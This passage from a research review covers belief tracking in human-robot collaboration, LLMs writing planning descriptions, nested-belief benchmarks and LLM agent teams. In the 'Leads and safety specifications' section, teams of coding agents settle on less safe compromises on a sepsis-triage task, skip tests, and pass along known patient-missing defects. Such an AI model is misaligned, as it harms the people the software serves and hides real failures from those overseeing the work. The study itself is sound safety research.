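| Domain | Older planner's success when initial beliefs differ | New planner's plans with a remark | The same, with delays allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking pasta | 6.9% | 69.5% | 65.2% |
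| Preparing boxes | 14.3% | 79.7% | 75.0% |
| Car maintenance | 0.0% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| Average | 7.1% | 72.6% | 68.1% |

Delays replaced few remarks, probably because most of the problems began with false beliefs that already existed, which delaying an action can't prevent. Favier and colleagues also keep a delay only if it doesn't make the human wait.

As in 2022, the human is a model inside the planner, so $c=1$ by construction. The model also has no fact for the pasta being absent, so someone who wrongly believes that the pasta is in the kitchen can stand there, see no pasta and go on believing it.

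Shekhar and colleagues went further in 2024 and modelled what the human thinks the robot may have done while they were apart. On a task with three cubes and two opaque boxes, planning took 16 minutes if the robot could take at most two actions unseen, and about three and a half hours if it could take four. The largest state in the harder version had only 14 possible worlds. They compute the policy in advance, which is reasonable, but if the human does something the policy doesn't cover, people are unlikely to wait hours for a new one. A template could help by limiting what the human expects the robot to do unseen.

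These papers report no results from testing either planner's belief reasoning with people. Shekhar and colleagues mention a user study, citing Favier (2024), in *Human-aware robot task planning*, but it tested how an earlier version adapted to people's choices. They were still evaluating the newer version.

### When to correct a false belief

The robot has to speak early enough to be useful without correcting every harmless mistake. Bolander and Grosinger, in *Epistemic Proactivity via Reasoning about Beliefs and Expectations using Plausibility Models*, use the example of Hanna, who thinks a dispenser contains sugar when it contains salt. She is also wrong about the colour of a car parked behind her house. The robot should mention the salt if she is about to put some in her coffee, and can probably leave out the car. A remark about the salt is useless once she has tasted the coffee.

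The formalism separates what Hanna *expects* of a future state from what she will *believe* when she gets there. Each agent has two relations between worlds. One ranks worlds by how plausible they seem to the agent beforehand, and the other links worlds the agent still won't be able to tell apart afterwards. Before tasting, Hanna ranks the sugar world above the salt world. She will be able to tell them apart after tasting, so the second relation doesn't link them. The robot can therefore represent that she expects sugar and will find salt, and look for an announcement that prevents the bad outcome. Finding one takes polynomial time in the size of the updated model.

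This accounts for harm, unlike Favier and colleagues' relevance test. The distinction also suits templates, because a template mostly supplies expectations, and a partner can have a false expectation about the next step while being right about the current situation.

*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) times the correction differently. Its robot works in a simulated home and is meant to stay silent until a false belief blocks somebody's task. In one example, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot does nothing until he fails to find it, then takes the apple out of the refrigerator and gives it to him. This avoids needless interruptions and works well in the apple example, but the correction would come too late for someone who had already put salt in their coffee.

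Zhang and colleagues' system, MindClaw, keeps a table that separates the facts from what each person believes, and has to fill it in as events unfold. It achieved a precise intervention rate of 36.63% and a task accuracy of 14.36%. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, stayed below 12.05% and 3.80% on the same measures when used directly. Favier and colleagues' planner solved every problem, but it received everybody's initial beliefs as input. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that finding out what a person believes is currently harder than planning once those beliefs are known.

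### What a template alone would miss

The pasta example shows most clearly what belief tracking adds. When the human comes back from the next room with the pasta, the stove is on and the salt is already in the water. Every landmark so far has been reached on time, so a robot that only monitors landmarks has no reason to act until the human adds salt again. Favier and colleagues' planner predicts this second salting before the human leaves the kitchen.

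Belief tracking can explain why a partner departs from a template, as the cube-sorting task shows. The human returns with a white cube and stands idle in front of two opaque boxes. A landmark monitor with a time limit would detect the pause but not the reason for it. Shekhar and colleagues' planner has kept track of the possibilities, so it can attribute the pause to the human not knowing which box is free. The robot says that the second box is empty, and the human can continue.

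Belief tracking would not help with the patient who refuses his pills. He knows where they are and that it is time to take them, so he has no false belief to detect. The only sign that he has departed from the template is the unreached landmark. A robot in a real home probably needs to monitor both beliefs and landmarks.

None of these studies compares, with the same partners, a robot that has only a template and one that also tracks beliefs. *Where Do You Mean?* (2026) describes a design that would suit this comparison, but for teams of robots. The experimenters replay a failed handoff twice from the same physical state, with the same earlier beliefs and the same report from a teammate. In one replay the robot chooses its next move using its updated belief, and in the other it scores the same options using the old one. They record whether the robot waits, inspects, repositions or leaves,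 and how often it leaves empty-handed. If the partner were a person and both replays used a shared template, the difference between the results would measure what belief tracking adds to the template.

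## Language models as modellers, belief trackers and teammates

A planner that reasons about beliefs needs a description of the task, which so far a person has had to write. A language model could write it instead, track the beliefs itself without a planner, or be one of the teammates. Researchers tested all three uses in 2025 and 2026, with quite different results.

### Writing the planner's input

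The goal is the easiest part of a planning description to hand over to a language model. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, had six language models translate goals that video game testers had written informally. All six translated more than 92% correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with 96%. That model dates from 2025, so current ones probably do at least as well. Some of the errors came from ambiguous wording, which a better model can't always resolve.

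Whole domains, with all their actions, are harder to check. *SPAR* (2025) had GPT and DeepSeek models write domains for aerial robots, and then nine problems for each domain. With its best method, a planner solved 95.19% of the problems. But problems are easier to solve when the domain is missing a precondition, so this rate is weak evidence of correctness. SPAR therefore also uses VAL, a standard plan validator, to test plans from the generated domain in a correct reference domain, and vice versa. If a plan from the generated domain fails in the reference domain, the model has probably left out a precondition. If a reference plan fails in the generated domain, the model has probably added a precondition or left out an effect.

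A builder with a new task has no reference domain to compare against and must rely on weaker checks. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) lists typical errors, such as undeclared objects, inconsistent predicates and missing initial facts, and uses a planner and validator to expose them. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) added a language-model critic and repeated repairs, and found that passing such checks and matching the reference description "can diverge substantially". *PDDLCoder* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 23 domains that tests only whether the resulting plans work, and does not claim that the descriptions are equivalent to the originals.

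*EnactToM*, the benchmark of simulated homes, comes closest of any of this work to epistemic domains. A coding agent writes each goal, including what one agent must know about another's knowledge. A program checks the syntax and the depth of nesting, two language models judge the task, and other agents then attempt it with all private information revealed. The researchers inspected 50 tasks by hand and found the depth valid in 49. When the trial runs were left out, 51% of the tasks were physically unsolvable, so a valid goal did not guarantee a solvable task.

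The coding agent wrote goals, though, not the rules for who notices which action. There seems to be no published test of a language model writing EPDDL or a social practice. Such tests matter because mistakes about who observes an action tend to pass the usual checks. If a model writes the robot's look under the cloth as an action that everyone fully observes, the file parses, the planner finds a plan, and the plank validator accepts the plan because the validator uses the same wrong description.

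A builder can catch such mistakes by writing a few belief questions with known answers, such as "After an unnoticed look, does the human believe that the robot knows the colour?" The landmarks already supplied by an interaction template could also be a source of tests. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) feeds landmarks and example plans back to a language model while it revises a domain.

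### Answering questions about nested beliefs

*DEL-ToM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used dynamic epistemic logic to train a checker for small language models. A program applied the product update to 20,000 generated stories to compute the correct belief after every sentence. GPT-4o-mini explained the same stories step by step, and the researchers trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish the correct steps in those explanations from the wrong ones. For a new story, a small model writes up to 1,024 explanations, and the checker's scores are used to choose among the answers. A simple majority vote didn't help, so the improvement came from the checking, not just the extra attempts.

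*Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents RecToM, which builds on the planners that compute beliefs from what agents have seen. A language model turns each sentence into facts. The system then constructs Anna's view of the events, Ben's view within Anna's, and so on, and reads the answer from the last view.

Both groups used Hi-ToM, a benchmark of stories in which people enter and leave rooms, move objects and make claims about where the objects are. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by modal depth. "Alone" means the model reasoned step by step without further help.

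| Model | Method | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Alone | 52.0 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 36.8 |
| | With the checker | 80.0 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | Alone | 79.8 | 79.3 | 70.2 | 46.0 |
| | With the checker | 85.0 | 90.0 | 82.5 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Alone | 88.8 | 60.0 | 68.8 | 71.3 |
| | With RecToM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Alone | 100 | 92.5 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
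| | With RecToM | 100 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |

The checker's results are probably slightly inflated, because Wu and colleagues report the best of four ways to combine its scores, and its training stories came from the same kind of generator as the test stories. On another researcher's hand-written stories, the checker still raised average accuracy for all four models tested, although the smallest got slightly worse at false beliefs.

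GPT-5.4 alone did better at depth 4 than at depth 2, which is odd if deeper questions are harder. An audit in *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests why. In 85% of Hi-ToM's depth-4 questions, compared with 67% at depth 2, the right answer is also the object's real location or the answer to a shallower question.

### Questions that need every level

The audit measures the *effective order* of a question. Suppose Anna, Ben and Cara see a cube go into a box, and Cara leaves. Anna and Ben then see it go into a drawer, and Ben leaves. Finally, Anna sees it go onto a shelf. Each belief depends on a different event:

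- Anna believes that the cube is on the shelf (third event).
- Anna believes that Ben believes it is in the drawer (second event).
- Anna believes that Ben believes that Cara believes it is in the box (first event).

For a question about a chain of $k$ agents, let $s_j$ be the latest event that settles the belief formed by the first $j$ of them. The effective order is the number of different events,

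$$r = |\{s_1,\dots,s_k\}| \le k.$$

In the example, $r=3$. If all three people had stayed and watched one another, the last move alone would determine the answer and $r$ would be 1, even though the question would have the same wording and modal depth. Only 3 of Hi-ToM's 120 depth-4 questions have an effective order of 4.

You and colleagues then wrote their own stories. Each story has five full-order questions, whose effective order equals their depth, with one at each depth from 1 to 5. It also has four control questions, most of which allow shortcuts. In October 2026 they reported results on the full-order questions for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, comparing prompting with their own method, HopTrace. In HopTrace, a language model reads the story once and records each event, who saw it and who knew that they saw it. An ordinary program then searches the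 records backwards for the event that settles each belief. The figures are averages over the four models.

| Method | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| RecToM | 74.5 | 64.8 | 49.0 | 45.0 | 41.3 |
| HopTrace | 91.8 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 81.0 |

With extended reasoning, the models alone reached 60.5% at depth 4 and 57.9% at depth 5, compared with 83.2% and 85.8% with HopTrace. These newer models narrowed the gap but did not close it. Stronger models have appeared since and may do better. People also did poorly in a small pilot where they couldn't reread the stories, answering about 9% of questions correctly at depths 4 and 5.

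The second column matters more for most builders. Muise, Belle and colleagues found that most useful applications need only depth 1 or 2. HopTrace adds less than two points at depth 1 and five at depth 2. An accuracy of 67% is too low for a robot that has to decide whether to warn somebody.

On a sample of 90 questions, HopTrace scored 73.1% with records written by models and 100% with correct ones, so its errors on that sample came from the records. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly as well when they applied the search rules themselves instead of using the search program, while the other two models fell to about 30%. The hard part is therefore establishing who saw what, as it was for MindClaw in the simulated home. In a planner with explicit observability rules, the modeller specifies this in advance.

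RecToM's perfect scores should also be read with some caution. When You and colleagues ran it on Hi-ToM with Gemini 3 Flash, it scored 67.5%, not the 98.5% originally reported. Hi-ToM contains every question twice, and for 138 of the 600 the two copies have different official answers. These conflicting answers could account for at most 23 points of the 31-point difference, so the two groups probably also implemented the method differently.

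### Using a belief to choose an action

A teammate has to act on what it knows about its partners. *EnactToM* tested this in May 2026 with seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini Pro. Agents in different rooms each had private information and a limited number of messages. On the hard tasks, the models correctly answered an average of 45.0% of questions about their partners' knowledge, but completed only 3% to 8% of the tasks. No model completed any hard task in all three attempts. In a sample of 40 failures, 37 were breakdowns such as telling a partner where an object belonged after the partner had already put it somewhere else.

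The researchers conclude that models can report what their partners know but can't reliably use it. But on the standard tasks, Gemini Flash completed 42.5% of the tasks and answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly, and Gemini Pro also did better on the tasks than on the questions. The researchers generated the hard tasks mostly from examples that models had failed, which would widen the gap they report between answering and acting. The safer conclusion is that a model's score on belief questions is a poor guide to its teamwork, whichever of the two is higher.

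### Leads and safety specifications

Fixed responsibilities might help such teams. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November with five Claude models: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. A manager agent divided a programming task among eight coders. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and another was to build a news recommender. Each task had a safety goal and a business goal, and no program could meet both.

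The teams chose less safe compromises than a single agent. The researchers then tried a group chat, a safety lead with authority to change any file, and a safety specification that the manager wrote for everyone. The table gives the average change in the safety score from the original team's, in percentage points. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

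| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Lead and specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |

Only the lead and specification together worked fairly reliably. The lead alone made no clear difference to the news recommender. The effect of the group chat varied widely between models. On the sepsis task, it raised Mythos Preview's score by 54 points and lowered Opus 4.6's by 3. On ten consulting tasks, an ethics lead with a safety document also worked best for Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap on those tasks.

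The lead and the specification seem to work in different ways. In the original teams, coders often didn't test the finished program, or saw that it missed patients and left the problem to somebody else. On the sepsis task, differences in testing, finding harm and trying to fix it accounted for 76% of the lead's benefit but only 6% of the specification's. The specification apparently just made the coders more cautious. The news task showed no clear pattern like this.

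The experiment measured safe conduct, not planning effort. A sepsis program can raise its score by treating more patients at greater cost, so a higher score doesn't mean the agents needed less work to coordinate.

### Does a shared description improve the work itself?

In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested whether code fits together when two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 each write half of a program without communicating. The combined programs passed 58% of their tests when the agents had a full specification, and 25% when they had only the names and inputs of the functions. A single agent scored 89% and 56% under the same conditions. The fuller specification helped the pair a great deal, but they stayed about 30 points behind the single agent at every level of detail.

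The design made disagreement likely because one agent was told to store data as lists and the other as dictionaries, and only the single agent could see the code that set up the data. Still, the design is a fair imitation of partners with different habits. A third agent that received both halves and the full specification got back to 89%, though it may simply have rewritten the program. Adding a report of the conflicts between the halves didn't help.

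*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) also found that warnings were of little use, because they came too late for agents working at the same time. In a test where agents had to adapt to a change in shared code, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5-Codex always succeeded when a planner had scheduled the work in advance, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 60% of the time. All three failed every time when they had only warnings. This supports agreeing on hand-overs beforehand, as a template does, although neither study used a template.

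The evidence for fixed roles is weaker. Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, gave three copies of a model the roles of planner, executor and reviewer, then removed the role instructions. They tested gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.3 70B on mathematics problems, and two of these models on science problems. The roles made the agents specialise, but the first answers were no more accurate than without the roles.

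Roles also made it harder to recover from a wrong answer, because the reviewer often withheld approval and the team missed the feedback that came with each submission. When the researchers forced a Gemma team to submit every round without changing its roles, it corrected 61% of its initial failures instead of 20%. The safety lead could act on a problem, whereas this reviewer could hold up the work, so builders should consider what a role lets an agent decide as well as the tasks it assigns.

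Accuracy also depends on which model takes which role. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) reports that accuracy rose by up to 44% when two different models each took the role they were better at, and fell by up to 36% when the same two swapped roles.

Agents can perform poorly when left to organise themselves. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, found that freely interacting teams did up to 41.1% worse than their best member on machine-learning tasks, even when they knew who the expert was, because they tended to average everybody's views. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) argues against assigning roles in advance, but its agents scored lowest for quality (0.503) with almost complete autonomy. They scored 0.724 in a pilot with a sequential protocol that limited their autonomy but left the roles open. In the tower example, that would mean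 keeping the rule about taking turns and dropping the rule about who places the triangle.
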